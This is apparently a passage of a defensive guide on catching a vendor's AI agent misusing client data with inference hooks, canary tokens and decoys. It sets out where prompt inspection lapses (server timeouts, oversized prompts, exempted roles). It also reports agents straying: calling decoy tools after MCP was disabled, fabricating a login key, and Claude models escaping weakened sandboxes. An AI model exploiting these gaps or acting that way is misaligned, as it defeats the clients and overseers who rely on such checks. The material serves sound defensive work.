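A separate check covers Claude's requests to tools before they run. This check is the most relevant to delegated agents because a tool may belong to an outside vendor. Suppose an employee asks Claude to pass the renewal accounts to the vendor's analysis tool, and Claude prepares a request with all 10,000 records. The client's server receives the request's contents and can stop it. According to Anthropic's *Develop an Inference hooks integration*, the server may also receive the tool's web address, but the address can be missing or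 unconfirmed. A rule based on the number of records is therefore safer than one based only on the destination. The server must allow or block all the tool requests in Claude's response together, so blocking the transfer would also block a harmless calendar search requested at the same time.

#### What passes without inspection

The announcement says the feature covers every prompt, but the documentation lists exceptions. Some features that Anthropic runs for an organization, such as automatic code reviews on GitHub, send the model requests that never reach the client's server. A small share of tool requests in voice conversations also goes unchecked. Levi's review says the feature does not cover voice mode at all, and describes only one kind of check, on prompts. Anthropic has extended the feature since that review, so a client should consult the current documentation.

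The settings can leave larger gaps. According to Anthropic's *Configure Inference hooks*, a prompt goes to the model uninspected by default if the client's server doesn't answer in time. The client can choose to block the prompt instead, but then the whole company loses access to Claude whenever the server breaks down. After repeated failures, Anthropic stops contacting the server and applies the client's chosen setting to everything until the server recovers or an administrator steps in. An administrator can also exempt certain roles, inspect only a percentage of requests, or use "shadow mode", in which the server gives verdicts but they don't block anything.

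Large prompts can also escape inspection. Conversations with large attachments can reach about 10 MB, but nginx, a common web server, rejects anything over 1 MB by default. Anthropic treats the rejection as a failure of the client's server, so the prompts containing the most data could go uninspected. A client should test the system with a file as large as its customer table, as well as with a short message containing a fake card number.

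If there are no denials, employees may have sent nothing sensitive, or the server may not have been inspecting their prompts. Anthropic's activity record lists individual prompts that went through because the server failed, but only under the default setting. Once Anthropic stops contacting the server, the record contains a single entry for the whole interruption.

The feature offers no protection in the case of the vendor's agent in the running example, because it covers only the client's own Claude Enterprise accounts. Vendors normally build agents on Anthropic's API or reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, none of which offer inference hooks. A client could require a vendor to check prompts in some other way, but the vendor would run the check.

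### Documents that an AI service could recognize

Raz and colleagues propose a way to recognize a client's documents even when they arrive from someone else's account. The client hides an identifier in the text of certain files, which the paper calls steganographic canaries (steganography is hiding one message inside another). An AI service checks incoming text for identifiers before the model reads it, and can block the request or warn the file's owner if it finds one. Unlike a classifier, the service doesn't need to judge whether the text is sensitive. The file also doesn't need to contact a server, as many canary tokens do.

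One version adds the identifier to an existing document by changing its characters in ways a reader wouldn't notice. The other has a small language model write a new document, encodes the identifier in its choice of words, and adds some character-level marks.

The software makes the identifier by combining a secret key, held by the client, with the file's name or number and keeping 128 bits of the result. The service looks for this value in a list of registered identifiers. With ten million identifiers on the list, the chance that a random value matches one is at most 10⁷ ÷ 2¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³². The researchers also tested digital signatures, which let the service store one public key for each client instead of the list. In 800 checks on unmarked text, they had no false alarms.

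They also tested whether the identifiers survive normal handling, using 100 files for each configuration. After copying, pasting and reformatting, they recovered the identifier from all of the marked existing documents and 99% of the generated ones. Routine clean-up by a receiving system gave the same results. The abstract gives 100% for all methods, but some individual marking techniques failed the clean-up test completely, so the results depend on combining techniques. After deliberate attempts to remove the identifier, they recovered it from 97% of the generated documents and none of the marked existing ones. Rewording the whole text removed the identifier from both kinds of document, so a summary of a marked document would not carry it.

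Generating the documents is less reliable than these rates suggest. In a separate timing test, 4% of attempts produced no usable document, so a client would have to check each document before planting it.

To test the whole system, the researchers ran experimental ransomware that sends stolen files to a language model to decide which are worth using. They put two canaries among 288 files and placed a filter between the ransomware and the model. They ran the test once with each version of the canary, and both times the filter recognized a marked file and cut off access to the model before the ransomware had encrypted anything. Two runs are too few to measure how reliably the filter works, and in both the marked file's text reached the filter unchanged.

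The researchers also ran the filter themselves, in front of a model on their own network. The hidden identifier has no effect unless a filter checks for it, so in commercial use the AI service would have to agree to run one, or all traffic would have to pass through one that the client controls. The paper does not specify how clients and services would exchange keys or how a service would report a match.

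Detection is also harder with a delegated agent, because its vendor is supposed to send the client's documents to a model. If the client marked one of the files needed for the renewal report, the model provider would recognize it during legitimate work, and blocking every marked file would stop the task. A match would be more informative if the agent had no reason to open the file, or if the file arrived months later from an unrelated company's account. The provider would therefore have to tell the client when the file arrived and from which account, which it might be unwilling to disclose about another customer.

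Some vendors run models on their own machines, so their agents can process a marked document without sending it to any outside service. The identifier would then go unnoticed unless the vendor ran the filter itself.

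## Kinds of canary token and what each alarm proves

The identifiers that Raz and colleagues hid in documents go unnoticed unless an AI service checks for them. A canary token works without the service's help, because anyone who uses it has to contact a system that the client or its token supplier controls, and that contact sets off the alarm. How much the alarm proves depends on what had to happen first. An alarm triggered by opening a file may mean only that a program opened it automatically, but a planted login triggers nothing until a person or program takes it out of the file and tries it.

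The security company Thinkst runs a free service that makes canary tokens. According to Thinkst's *Canarytokens.org*, each token contains a unique identifier, and the service alerts the owner when someone uses the token. The alert includes the owner's memo saying where the token is. Thinkst's *What are Canarytokens?* advises putting each token in only one place, so that an alert points to a single file or record.

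### Web addresses and host names

The simplest token is a web address that the client has never given to anyone else. When a browser or other program requests the page, the owner's server records the time, the network address the request came from and the user agent, which is the requesting software's description of itself.

A host name, the part of a web address that identifies the server, can also be a token on its own. Suppose the client owns the domain northfield.example and puts the name a7k2.northfield.example in a file that goes to the vendor. Three months later, a program on someone's computer finds the name and tries to connect to it:

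1. The computer needs the server's numerical address. It has none stored, because nobody has looked up this name before, so it asks a resolver, a server that looks up addresses for many computers. An internet provider, an employer or a public service usually runs the resolver.
2. The resolver has no stored answer either. It asks one of the internet's root servers, which refers it to the servers for names ending in ".example". Those refer it to the client's own name server. A busy resolver often remembers these referrals and can skip this step.
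3. The resolver asks the client's name server for the address of a7k2.northfield.example. The name server finds "a7k2" on its list of tokens, records the time and the resolver's address, and sends the client an alert.
4. The name server returns an address, which the resolver passes to the computer. If the computer then requests a page from that address, the client's web server records the request too.

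A client that uses Thinkst's service doesn't need its own servers, because Thinkst's name server answers the lookup and sends the alert. The alert usually arrives within a minute or so, since it doesn't wait for a log.

The lookup alone reveals the address of the resolver, which may serve a whole company or, if it is public, millions of users. The computer's own public address appears only if it then requests the page. The number of alerts is also a poor guide to the number of readers. A resolver stores each answer for a while, so ten people at one company could look up the name and cause a single alert.

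Host-name tokens work in some places where web-address tokens don't. Thinkst's *How do Canaries communicate with the Canary Console* explains that the company's decoy devices report back through name lookups because most networks let these out even when they restrict other traffic. An agent's working environment might also let lookups out while restricting other traffic.

A lookup can also carry a short message. Thinkst's *DNS Canarytoken* describes how a program can add encoded text to the front of the host name. A host name can have at most 253 characters, and the token uses about 50. The encoding turns every 5 bytes into 8 characters, so the remaining 200 or so can hold about 125 bytes. A decoy script could use that space to report the name of the machine running it.

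An alarm from either token proves that some program had the address and tried to reach it. It does not prove that a person read the file, because many programs follow links automatically. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* calls planted web addresses the noisiest kind of token for this reason.

### Documents that contact a server

A canary document is a Word, Excel or PDF file that uses the same mechanism. It contains a reference to the token owner's server, and the application contacts that server when it opens the file. The alert arrives about as fast as one from a web address and contains similar details. Thinkst also offers Word and Excel files with a macro, a small program that tries to collect more information about the computer and its user. A client should get legal advice before sending a vendor a file that runs code on the vendor's machines.

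Suppose the client puts a canary document in the folder for the renewal report. If the alarm comes from the vendor's network ten minutes after the task starts, the agent has probably opened the file, which the client allowed. An alarm from a home internet connection three months later is much more serious, because the file still existed and may have reached someone outside the vendor. Even then, the alarm proves only that someone or something opened the file, not that anyone used the contents.

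The client learns very little if a canary document never raises an alarm. Thinkst says these tokens are most reliable where the owner controls the installed applications, the internet access and which program opens each file type. The client controls none of these on a vendor's machines.

### Cloud credentials with no permissions

A planted cloud credential triggers an alarm when someone tries to log in with it, not when an agent reads it. The most common kind is an AWS access key. Bourke and Grzelak recommend these keys in *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (2018) because attackers find them so interesting. Thinkst makes similar tokens for Microsoft Azure and Slack.

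Thinkst's *Canarytokens' new member* (2017) explains how an AWS key token works. When a client requests one, a program in Thinkst's AWS account creates a user with no permissions and issues it an access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret. The client saves both in a file that looks like any other credentials file. Anyone who finds the key can do nothing important with it, and the user belongs to Thinkst's account, so the client's systems are not at risk.

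Suppose someone with a copy of the file tries to use the key to create a new AWS user, as Thinkst does in its demonstration. Their software signs the request with the secret and sends it to AWS. AWS refuses because the key's user has no permission to create anything. CloudTrail, the auditing service that also records file reads on S3, still logs the attempt. The entry contains the user name, the key's identifier, the command, the network address it came from, and the software that sent it.

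CloudTrail passes the entry to another logging service, CloudWatch. A filter there picks out activity by users of this kind and starts a small program, which forwards its details to Thinkst's token server. The server matches the details to the client's token and sends an email with the network address, the user agent and the client's memo.

The key has to be real because CloudTrail leaves out requests with invalid credentials. A client can also build its own alarm by following instructions from Rapid7 (2016), another security company. Rapid7 suggested creating the user in an AWS account separate from the client's normal systems.

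Most of the delay comes from Amazon's logging. Thinkst's *AWS API Keys Canarytoken* gives the delay as 2 to 30 minutes, so the alert for the 2:00 attempt should arrive between 2:02 and 2:30. Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, notes that AWS does not guarantee how quickly CloudTrail delivers an entry.

CloudTrail also doesn't record every kind of request. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a second check, which uses an AWS report on when each key was last used. AWS produces the report at most once every four hours, so this alert could arrive as late as 6:00 p.m. It would show the AWS service involved, but not the command or the network address.

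An alarm from a planted key proves more than an alarm from a document, because someone had to extract the key and act on it. However, the key detects only people or programs looking for cloud access. A data broker who bought the customer list for its email addresses would have no reason to try the key.

#### How a planted key exposed a break-in at Grafana Labs

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes how planted AWS keys revealed a theft. The company, which makes monitoring software, had put the keys among its GitHub secrets, which are stored credentials that automated jobs use. Some keys were available across the whole organization, and others belonged to a single repository (one project's code and files). An alarm from an organization-wide key would show that someone had broken in somewhere, while one from a repository key would also identify the project.

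On April 26, 2025, a flaw in one automated job let an outsider obtain some of the secrets. The attacker then ran TruffleHog, a tool that finds credentials and checks whether they work. TruffleHog sent AWS a request to identify the user one of the planted keys belonged to. That request set off the alarm, and Thinkst's service sent an alert to the company's Slack channel. According to Grafana Labs, its staff used the alert to find the exact entry point and contained the intrusion within minutes.

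The attacker tried to remove the evidence by deleting from GitHub their copy of the code, their proposed changes and the records of the jobs they had run, but this could not remove an alert that had already reached Slack.

The investigation, which lasted until May 12, found unauthorized access to secrets in five public repositories, but no changes to the company's code, no unauthorized access to its production systems and no exposure of customer or personal data. The company replaced all the exposed credentials.

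The alarm showed that someone had taken a secret and tested it, but not what else the attacker had taken or whether customer data was safe. Grafana Labs reviewed its access logs in full to answer those questions. It also warns that the network address in an alert may not be the attacker's own, because the attacker may be using a virtual private network (VPN).

The attacker had no right to read those secrets, whereas a delegated agent has permission to read the client's files. The same token would still work in a file that the agent may read, because reading the key doesn't set off the alarm. But the client would learn less from the alarm than Grafana Labs did, which could trace the theft to one repository. The client would know only that the key had left the shared folder and that someone had tried it. The vendor, a subcontractor or a thief who had broken into either company's systems could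 be responsible.

### Email addresses and phone numbers

Planted email addresses can also go outside customer records. Bourke and Grzelak suggest putting false internal addresses in a company's content management system, so that spam sent to them reveals that someone has been looking through the system.

The alert in this case is the message itself. It arrives seconds after someone sends it, but that could be months after the leak, or never. The text of the message may be better evidence than its sender or date. Suppose the address is in a false customer record with a renewal date of January 12, and a competitor writes on January 5 to offer a better price "before your contract ends next week". The competitor almost certainly had the renewal date as well as the address. A generic advertisement would prove less, since someone could have collected the address without the rest of the record.

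Phone numbers work the same way, but a call is weaker evidence because automated diallers try numbers at random and phone companies reassign old ones. The evidence is much stronger if the caller asks for the fictitious customer by name. Caller ID does not reliably identify the caller, so the client should keep any voicemail.

These alarms show that someone used the data, though not necessarily against the client's wishes. If the task includes writing to customers, an honest agent will write to the fake customer too.

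### Decoy database records

According to Bourke and Grzelak, a false database record can serve as a honeytoken if querying it alerts the owner. This works in a table the agent has no reason to read. Thinkst's *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025) describes a tool that creates decoy tables, file stores and stored secrets in the client's AWS account. It also sets up CloudTrail so that activity on any of them triggers an email. Such an alarm proves that someone requested a decoy, but doesn't show what they did with it.

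An alert on access doesn't work for a false record among the 10,000 that the agent may read, because the agent would trigger it every time it did its job. The client can learn that such a record was copied only when someone contacts the fictitious customer or the data surfaces. An email or call to the address or phone number in the record can trigger an automatic alert. If the record appears in a list for sale, no alert is triggered, so the client finds out only if it searches for the name or someone else reports it. The list might contain only the false customer from the client's table, so the client should compare the other entries with its table before concluding that all 10,000 records have leaked.

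Zeltser describes a MySQL database export containing a token that sends an alert when someone imports the file. Importing a file takes more effort than opening it, so this alarm is good evidence that someone intended to work with the data.

### Decoy tool servers

In June 2026, Thinkst released a token for AI agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to connect to outside tools. The token is a false entry in the configuration file that lists the servers offering those tools, and it points to a server that Thinkst runs.

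An agent that uses the file first connects to the server and requests a list of its tools, and may then call one. According to Thinkst's *One for all the models out there!*, the client can choose to be alerted to any connection or only to tool calls. Thinkst recommends the first option for organizations that don't use MCP and the second for those that do. The alert contains the network address, the type of request and the name of any tool called. The decoy tools appear to give access to credentials for other services, so nobody should need them for a renewal report.

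Zeltser's *Build a Decoy MCP Server to Catch AI Agent Attackers* describes a decoy server that clients can run themselves and that reports what an agent sent to its tools. In his sample alert, an agent called a fake database tool and asked for every user whose email address contains "@admin". Zeltser treats a request for the list of tools as a sign of exploration and a tool call as a sign of intent.

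A delegated agent's call to a decoy tool may not prove intent. Thinkst tested a coding agent in an editor where the organization had turned MCP off. The agent read the configuration file anyway and wrote its own commands to contact the server and list the tools. When the tester asked it to call one, it did. A vendor's agent might likewise call a decoy tool just to finish its task, even if nobody at the vendor wanted the client's credentials. The client's own agents can also set off the alarm unless the client tells them to ignore the decoy entry.

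Zeltser suggests having the decoy tool return a planted AWS key. The tool call then triggers one alert, and any attempt to use the key triggers another. If only the first alert occurs, an overeager agent is a plausible explanation. The second would mean that the agent, or someone with access to its data, tried the key.

### Comparing the alarms

The table shows which of the five events, from reading to use, each token can give evidence of. "If late" means the alarm is evidence of retention only if it comes after the task has stopped needing the data. "If an outsider" means other evidence, such as the sender of a message, must point to someone other than the vendor and its approved subcontractors. All entries assume that the data left through the vendor, not through a leak from the client's own systems.

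| Token | Reading | Temporary copying | Retention | Disclosure | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web address or host name | A program read the address | Yes | If late | If an outsider | No |
| Canary document | A program opened the file | Yes | If late | If an outsider | No |
| Cloud credential | Yes | Yes | If late | If an outsider | Someone tried the key |
| Email address or phone number | Yes | Yes | If late | If an outsider | Someone made contact |
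| Decoy table with an alert on access | Someone requested the data | If the database delivered it | No | No | No |
| Decoy record that surfaces elsewhere | Yes | Yes | If late | If an outsider | Only if someone acted on it |
| Decoy tool server | An agent read the configuration | Yes | If late | If an outsider | If it called a tool |

A late alarm proves that a copy survived, but not who kept it. The vendor might have passed the file to a subcontractor and deleted its own copy on time. The last column also needs careful reading, because an attempt to use a planted key doesn't prove that anyone used the customer records stored beside it.

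No token in the table is sure to detect a vendor that keeps the data and does nothing with it. A false email address raises an alarm only when it receives a message, and a key only when someone tries to use it. The tokens may also miss a vendor that trains a model on the data, unless someone later acts on what the model has learned.

### Does a token have to look real?

Most tokens work only if someone takes them for the real thing. Weinberg (2026), in *PHANTOM*, tested whether false credentials are more convincing when software tailors them to the organization that plants them. His program made 32 tokens, one of each of eight types for four invented organizations. He compared them with 32 from generic templates, using a score between 0 and 1:

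*believability = 0.2 × correct format + 0.3 × fit with the organization + 0.2 × statistical resemblance to real credentials + 0.3 × human acceptance*

The tailored tokens averaged 0.778 and the generic ones averaged 0.576. Both kinds scored about the same on format, so the difference came from the other parts of the score.

The paper also reports that human acceptance rose from 6.2% to 100%, but no people took part. A formula estimated what human reviewers would think, with more than half its weight on how well the token fits the organization. The percentages are the shares of tokens whose overall believability reached 0.65: 2 of the 32 generic tokens and all 32 tailored ones. The test is partly circular because the program adds details about the organization, and those details raise the score.

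Weinberg also tested whether simulated scanners, which he wrote for the experiment, would flag the tokens as fake. The average probability was 13% for the tailored tokens and 39% for the generic ones. These figures may not hold for real scanning tools.

A tailored token may be more convincing, but confirming this would require a test with real people, agents or scanners. Weinberg names a larger study with security professionals as future work. The experiment also covered only credentials and configuration files, so its figures don't apply to false customers. A client can run a small test by hiding one false customer among 19 real ones and asking several colleagues to find it. If they are only guessing, each has a one in 20 chance of succeeding.

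### Official advice on decoys

On September 16, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first guidance on decoys, *Using Cyber Decoys to Strengthen Detection and Response*. In its definition of honeytokens, CISA writes that "any interaction strongly suggests malicious or otherwise unauthorized activity" (quoted in Starks, 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*).

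CISA wrote the guide mainly for organizations that run critical infrastructure, including small ones with little money for security. The guide rates honeytokens as low in complexity and honeypots as medium to high, according to *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks* (Mascellino, 2026). One of its examples is a fake spreadsheet called "Project_Metrics.xlsx" in a shared folder that the organization monitors.

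CISA also recommends using tools that an organization already owns, including data loss prevention (DLP) software. A DLP rule that looks for one fictitious customer's full name is easy to write and should cause few false alarms, though it covers only the channels the client can inspect.

Zorz (2026), in *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using*, lists CISA's criteria for a good tripwire, its word for a decoy with an alarm. The tripwire should reflect the threats the organization faces, and contact with it should be distinguishable from normal behavior. The organization's existing monitoring must be able to detect contact, and staff need a clear procedure for responding. CISA also warns that a decoy must not give an attacker a way into real systems, which is one reason to plant keys with no permissions.

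The guide is about intruders, who have no legitimate reason to touch anything. Its definition fits a decoy table that the vendor's agent has no reason to open, but not a false record that the agent is allowed to read. For such a record, the client has to set the alarm on something an honest agent would not do, such as contacting the fictitious customer when the task involves only a report.

CISA's guidance is not mandatory. Zeltser (2026), in *Is Cyber Deception a Must-Have This Time?*, wrote in November that he had not seen major security frameworks, contracts or insurance policies require decoys. A client that wants to use decoys with a vendor will probably have to decide for itself whether to mention them in the contract.

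## Planting canaries in data an agent is allowed to read

An honest agent will read a false customer record along with the real ones, so an alarm triggered by reading it wouldn't prove wrongdoing. Raz and colleagues point out that access controls limit who can read a file but don't prevent an authorized reader from leaking it.

An out-of-scope decoy is an item the client plants where the agent can reach it but has no reason to touch it, so any access shows that the agent has gone beyond its task. An in-scope canary is part of the data the agent may read, and only later use of that data triggers it. It can therefore reveal what happened to the data after an agent did exactly what the client asked.

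### Decoys outside the task

Suppose the client's database also contains a table of invented salary payments, and the vendor's account has permission to read it. The renewal report has nothing to do with salaries, so if the agent queries that table, it has gone beyond its task. Zeltser suggests using such decoys to detect when an approved AI agent oversteps its limits. In *Honeypots for AI Agents*, an engineer writing as obormot compares such an agent to an intruder who probes parts of a network they have no legitimate reason to access.

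Decoys can go in many places besides databases. *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) mentions folders outside the agent's working area, the names of servers where agents should never run, and network services the agent has no reason to contact. Tracebit sells decoy files containing planted credentials, which a client can put on a shared drive or in Salesforce, a system for customer records.

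Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) combines decoys with inference hooks, checks that Claude Enterprise customers can place in front of the model. If an agent reads a decoy and includes its text in the next prompt, the hook blocks the request. A vendor's agent doesn't run on the client's Claude account, so the client has to rely on an alarm from its own database or file store.

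The decoy has to be clearly outside the task. An agent asked to look for anything unusual in the company's accounts could reasonably open a salary table. The client should state the limits in its instructions, for example by telling the agent to use only the customer table. If the agent then reads the salary table, the vendor can't argue that it was just being thorough. The client should also set the alarm to go off only when the vendor's identity reads the decoy, because backup programs and search tools may read every table. The client should never give the vendor access to real data just to make a decoy reachable.

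An alarm from the salary table proves that the agent read something it didn't need, but the reason may be innocent, because some software looks through every available table before it starts work. The decoy also can't detect copying of the customer table. If the agent follows its instructions and the vendor then sells the customer list, nobody reads the salary table.

### How often agents touch decoys

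Companies that sell decoys have run several of the recent tests. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (September 2026) introduced a decoy web service that greets visiting agents, offers to help them and asks them questions. On Thinkst's own test networks, agents built on a range of models "trip over these Canaries 100% of the time". Thinkst doesn't say how many runs it did, so the percentage is hard to assess.

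The agents' answers to the decoy are less reliable than the alarm. In one of Thinkst's examples, an agent asked to identify its machine's login key made one up. A client using such a service should treat the agent's contact with the decoy as evidence but check anything the agent says.

Thinkst also recommends breadcrumbs, which are files that point to a decoy, such as a note on a shared drive that describes the decoy service. Breadcrumbs make sense against intruders, but they are a bad idea in a folder that the client has told a vendor's agent to read. An agent that follows such a note is arguably acting on guidance in the client's own documents, so the alarm would prove very little.

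Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, published on November 18, 2026, reports tests of a version of ARTEX, attack software in which a team of AI agents receives a goal and plans how to reach it. The agents started with limited permissions in a replica of a company's AWS account and tried to gain more permissions or reach protected data. They touched a canary in all 59 runs, but the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5% (3 ÷ 59).

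Tracebit tested six models. The median time to the first touch was about 1.5 minutes for GPT-5.6 Cyber, 12.5 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, and under 5 minutes for each of the other four. Agents achieved a goal in 11 of the runs, in a median time of 12 to 48 minutes depending on the model. A defender would usually have had some time to respond after the first alarm.

Some of the evidence comes from sources other than sellers. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, a USENIX Security paper, reports defenses that protected 11 practice machines from attacking agents with a 100% success rate. The defenses combined honeytokens with traps and other techniques, so the result doesn't show how well honeytokens work alone.

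All three tests used attacking agents. An attacker doesn't know where the valuable data is, so its agents search widely, which makes them more likely to touch a decoy. An agent writing a renewal report can go straight to the table it needs and may not look anywhere else. The 100% figures are therefore probably much too high for agents doing assigned work.

In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) studied a situation closer to the client's. They gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach, and usually placed something useful outside. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, reduced this by up to 96%, which is another reason to write the limits into the instructions.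 Pogorelec reports that Anthropic replayed sessions from this test and found that planted tokens would have interrupted 1,209 of 1,294 recorded escapes.

### Canaries inside the task

As an in-scope canary, the client might add a fictitious customer called Tom Hallett to the copy of the table that the vendor's agent reads. Hallett has a customer number, a renewal date and an email address that appears nowhere else. The agent can read his record, sort it and include it in the report without setting off the alarm, which goes off only when someone sends email to that address.

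The same record can work long after the data has left the client's systems. Weinberg notes that using a stolen honeytoken can expose the thief even if the owner missed the original break-in. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes how the security firm Dragos applied the same idea by putting unique fake secrets in about two million AI prompts.

*WiP* (2024), a paper on combining several layers of deception, describes an experiment by Shabtai and colleagues that resembles the client's situation. Students played bankers who handled a list of loan requests. They earned a commission for approving a loan and a larger one for misusing the data by referring the customer to a private lender. When 20% of the requests were fake, the researchers detected all the loans the students referred elsewhere.

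The students had permission to read every request, as a delegated agent does, so reading a fake one proved nothing. But the experiment was easier than the client's task in two ways. The researchers could observe the referrals, whereas a client can't see what a vendor does with a customer list. They also used a very high share of fakes, 20%. To match that, the client would need to add 2,500 false customers to its 10,000 real ones.

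Another approach is to watch what the agent writes. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) tests ways to detect an agent that reveals credentials after someone tricks it with hidden instructions. One of them places honeytokens beside the real credentials. The method requires access to the agent's output and, for some of its checks, to the model's internal activity. It also assumes an honest model provider and a secure system for running the agent. A client that hires an outside vendor doesn't have this access and can't safely make those assumptions.

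### The planting procedure

The client should first decide which event it wants to detect, since this determines the token. If it is worried that someone will sell the customer list, it needs planted email addresses or phone numbers. If it is worried that someone will search the files for passwords, a planted cloud key is better. To detect an agent that strays from its task, the client needs a decoy outside the scope of that task.

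The client should consider whether honest work could set off the alarm. For example, a vendor's software may check that customers' email addresses exist by contacting the mail server without sending a message. This check would set off an alarm that responds to any contact with the server, so the client should set the alarm to respond only to a delivered message. Canary documents and web addresses are harder to use without false alarms, because an agent may open the file or follow the link as part of its job. The client can still plant them if it is prepared to disregard alarms until the task is over.

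Each token should be unique to one vendor, one task and one date. If Hallett's address were in both the December and January tables, a message to him in March wouldn't show which copy had leaked. A client that sends 20 false customers to each of three vendors every month would need 720 different ones a year, so it would have to create them with software. The work of maintaining decoys is one reason many companies have avoided them. Zeltser recalls that in 2019 an analyst at Gartner, a research firm, advised buyers to check sellers' claims about how many hours of maintenance their products need.

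If the task is monthly and all 20 false customers disappeared from the January table, an honest agent might report that the company had lost 20 accounts. The client can instead add new false customers each month as ordinary new accounts and record the old ones as having ended their contracts.

#### The token register

The token register is the client's private list of which token went to which vendor, task and date. The client should fill in each entry before it plants the token, because an alarm from a forgotten token is almost useless. A simple register might look like this:

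| Token | Location | Vendor and task | Date planted | What should set it off | Expected during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Hallett's email address | Vendor A's copy of the customer table | Vendor A, renewal report | December 7, 2026 | A delivered message | Nothing |
| Cloud key 14 | Text file in the renewal folder | Vendor A, renewal report | December 7, 2026 | An attempt to use the key | Nothing |
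| Invented salary table | Customer database | Vendor A, renewal report | December 7, 2026 | A query from Vendor A's account | Nothing |

The register should also name the person who handles an alarm, and a deputy, since that person may have left the company by the time an alarm arrives. It must be stored where no vendor's agent can read it. A spreadsheet on the shared drive would be a poor choice, because an agent that read it could identify every token.

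#### Testing, planting and retiring a token

Each token needs one test to show that it works and another to show that it doesn't raise false alerts. For Hallett's address, an employee can send a message from an outside account and check that the alert reaches the right person with the right label. The employee should record the time of the test in the register so that nobody later mistakes the alert for a leak.

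To check that ordinary work doesn't trigger a token, the client can first run the whole task on the planted data with its own staff or an agent it controls. Any alarm during this rehearsal means that it can. A rented phone number needs a longer test. It may receive calls for a previous owner, so the client should monitor it for a few weeks before using it. CISA recommends a tougher test. In its example, according to Zorz, staff at a water company simulate attacks to test and improve their decoys.

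The client should turn on the access log, then plant the token, and only then give the vendor access. It should also scatter the false customers through the table. If it added all 20 at the end and the vendor's software kept only the first 1,000 rows in a log, that log would contain real customers but no canaries.

Some decoys raise legal questions, particularly if they run code or collect information about people. A US government security standard, as reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*, notes that an organization may need to consult its lawyers before deploying them.

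Retiring a token means removing it from the data the client gives out but continuing to monitor it, because a list stolen in December may not reach a buyer until the following autumn. If the client lets its email domain expire in the meantime, messages to Hallett will fail or go to the domain's new owner. The client also shouldn't delete the user behind a planted AWS key, because CloudTrail doesn't record requests with invalid credentials. If a token has to stop working, for instance because the client gives up a phone number, the register should record the date.

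### Keeping fictitious customers out of the company's business

Invented customers can cause trouble if the client treats them as real, so it is safest to keep them out of the original table. Most databases can create a view, a saved query that other programs can read as if it were a table. The client can make a view that combines the 10,000 real records with the 20 false ones and give the vendor access only to that. The client's billing and mailing systems continue to use the original table.

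This isn't possible if the agent has to work in the live system. The client then needs a list of the false customer numbers and must exclude them from every process that bills customers, writes to them or counts them for the company's accounts. It should keep this list with the token register, because the agent would also see a column in the table that marked customers as false.

#### Correcting the report

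The false customers will still affect the agent's work, but the client can often correct the result. Suppose 5 of the 20 have renewal dates in the period the report covers. An accurate report will list 405 accounts. If each false contract is worth $1,000 and the report gives a total of $485,000, the correct figures are:

- Accounts due for renewal: 405 − 5 = 400
- Total value: $485,000 − 5 × $1,000 = $480,000
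- Average value: $480,000 ÷ 400 = $1,200

The uncorrected average would have been about $1,198. The client should make these corrections and delete the five accounts before the report goes to its sales staff. Otherwise someone in sales may write to Hallett about his renewal and set off the alarm.

Subtraction doesn't work for every kind of result. If the agent uses the table to build a model of which customers are likely to leave, the false customers will influence the model's predictions for the real ones. The effect of 20 false customers among 10,000 will probably be too small to notice, but several hundred might make a noticeable difference. The client could check by running the analysis again without them.

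The company should also put the false addresses on its mailing system's do-not-contact list. If the task involves writing to customers, the client can ask the agent for drafts, remove the ones to false customers and send the rest itself. The false addresses then receive mail only if someone else writes to them.

#### Avoiding real people's details

A false record should not lead anyone to a real person. *Mirage* (2010), a paper about protecting stock data in shops, notes that it is fairly easy to generate large amounts of realistic personal data. But such data can match someone by accident. Almost any believable name belongs to somebody, which is harmless if the rest of the record doesn't point to that person.

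The client should therefore control every contact detail it invents, using email addresses on a domain it owns, phone numbers it rents, and postal mailboxes it is allowed to use. If it picks a street address at random, a real household might get the junk mail. One in ten random card numbers passes the check-digit test and could belong to a real account. If the record needs a card number, the client can use one from a card of its own that it has closed.

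A real customer's record with only the name changed looks convincing, but it still contains information about a real person, possibly including their address or complaints. The client should check that none of its invented customers has the same name as a real one, or an honest agent may merge the two records.

### How many decoy records are needed

The more decoys the client plants, the more likely it is that the vendor's copy will include at least one. Suppose the client plants *k* decoys and the vendor copies a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the table. Let *q* be the chance that someone later uses a copied decoy in a way the client notices. For example, if a buyer emails one in ten of the addresses on a stolen list and spam filters stop half of those messages, *q* is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

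The vendor copies any particular decoy with probability *f*, and the client then notices its use with probability *q*. The chance that this decoy reveals the copy is therefore *fq*, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − *fq*. For the client to miss the copy, all *k* decoys have to fail, which happens with probability (1 − *fq*)<sup>*k*</sup> if they are independent. This gives:

*chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − fq)<sup>k</sup>*

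Suppose the client has 20 decoys in 10,000 records. If the vendor copies 1,000 records and the client notices every use (*q* = 1), the chance of detecting the copying is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. The formula assumes each record is copied independently, which isn't quite true when the vendor copies exactly 1,000, but the error here is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The table gives the chance of detection with 20 decoys, and the number of decoys needed to raise it to 95%:

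| Share of the table copied | 20 decoys, *q* = 1 | 20 decoys, *q* = 0.05 | Decoys for 95%, *q* = 1 | Decoys for 95%, *q* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 64% | 1 | 59 |
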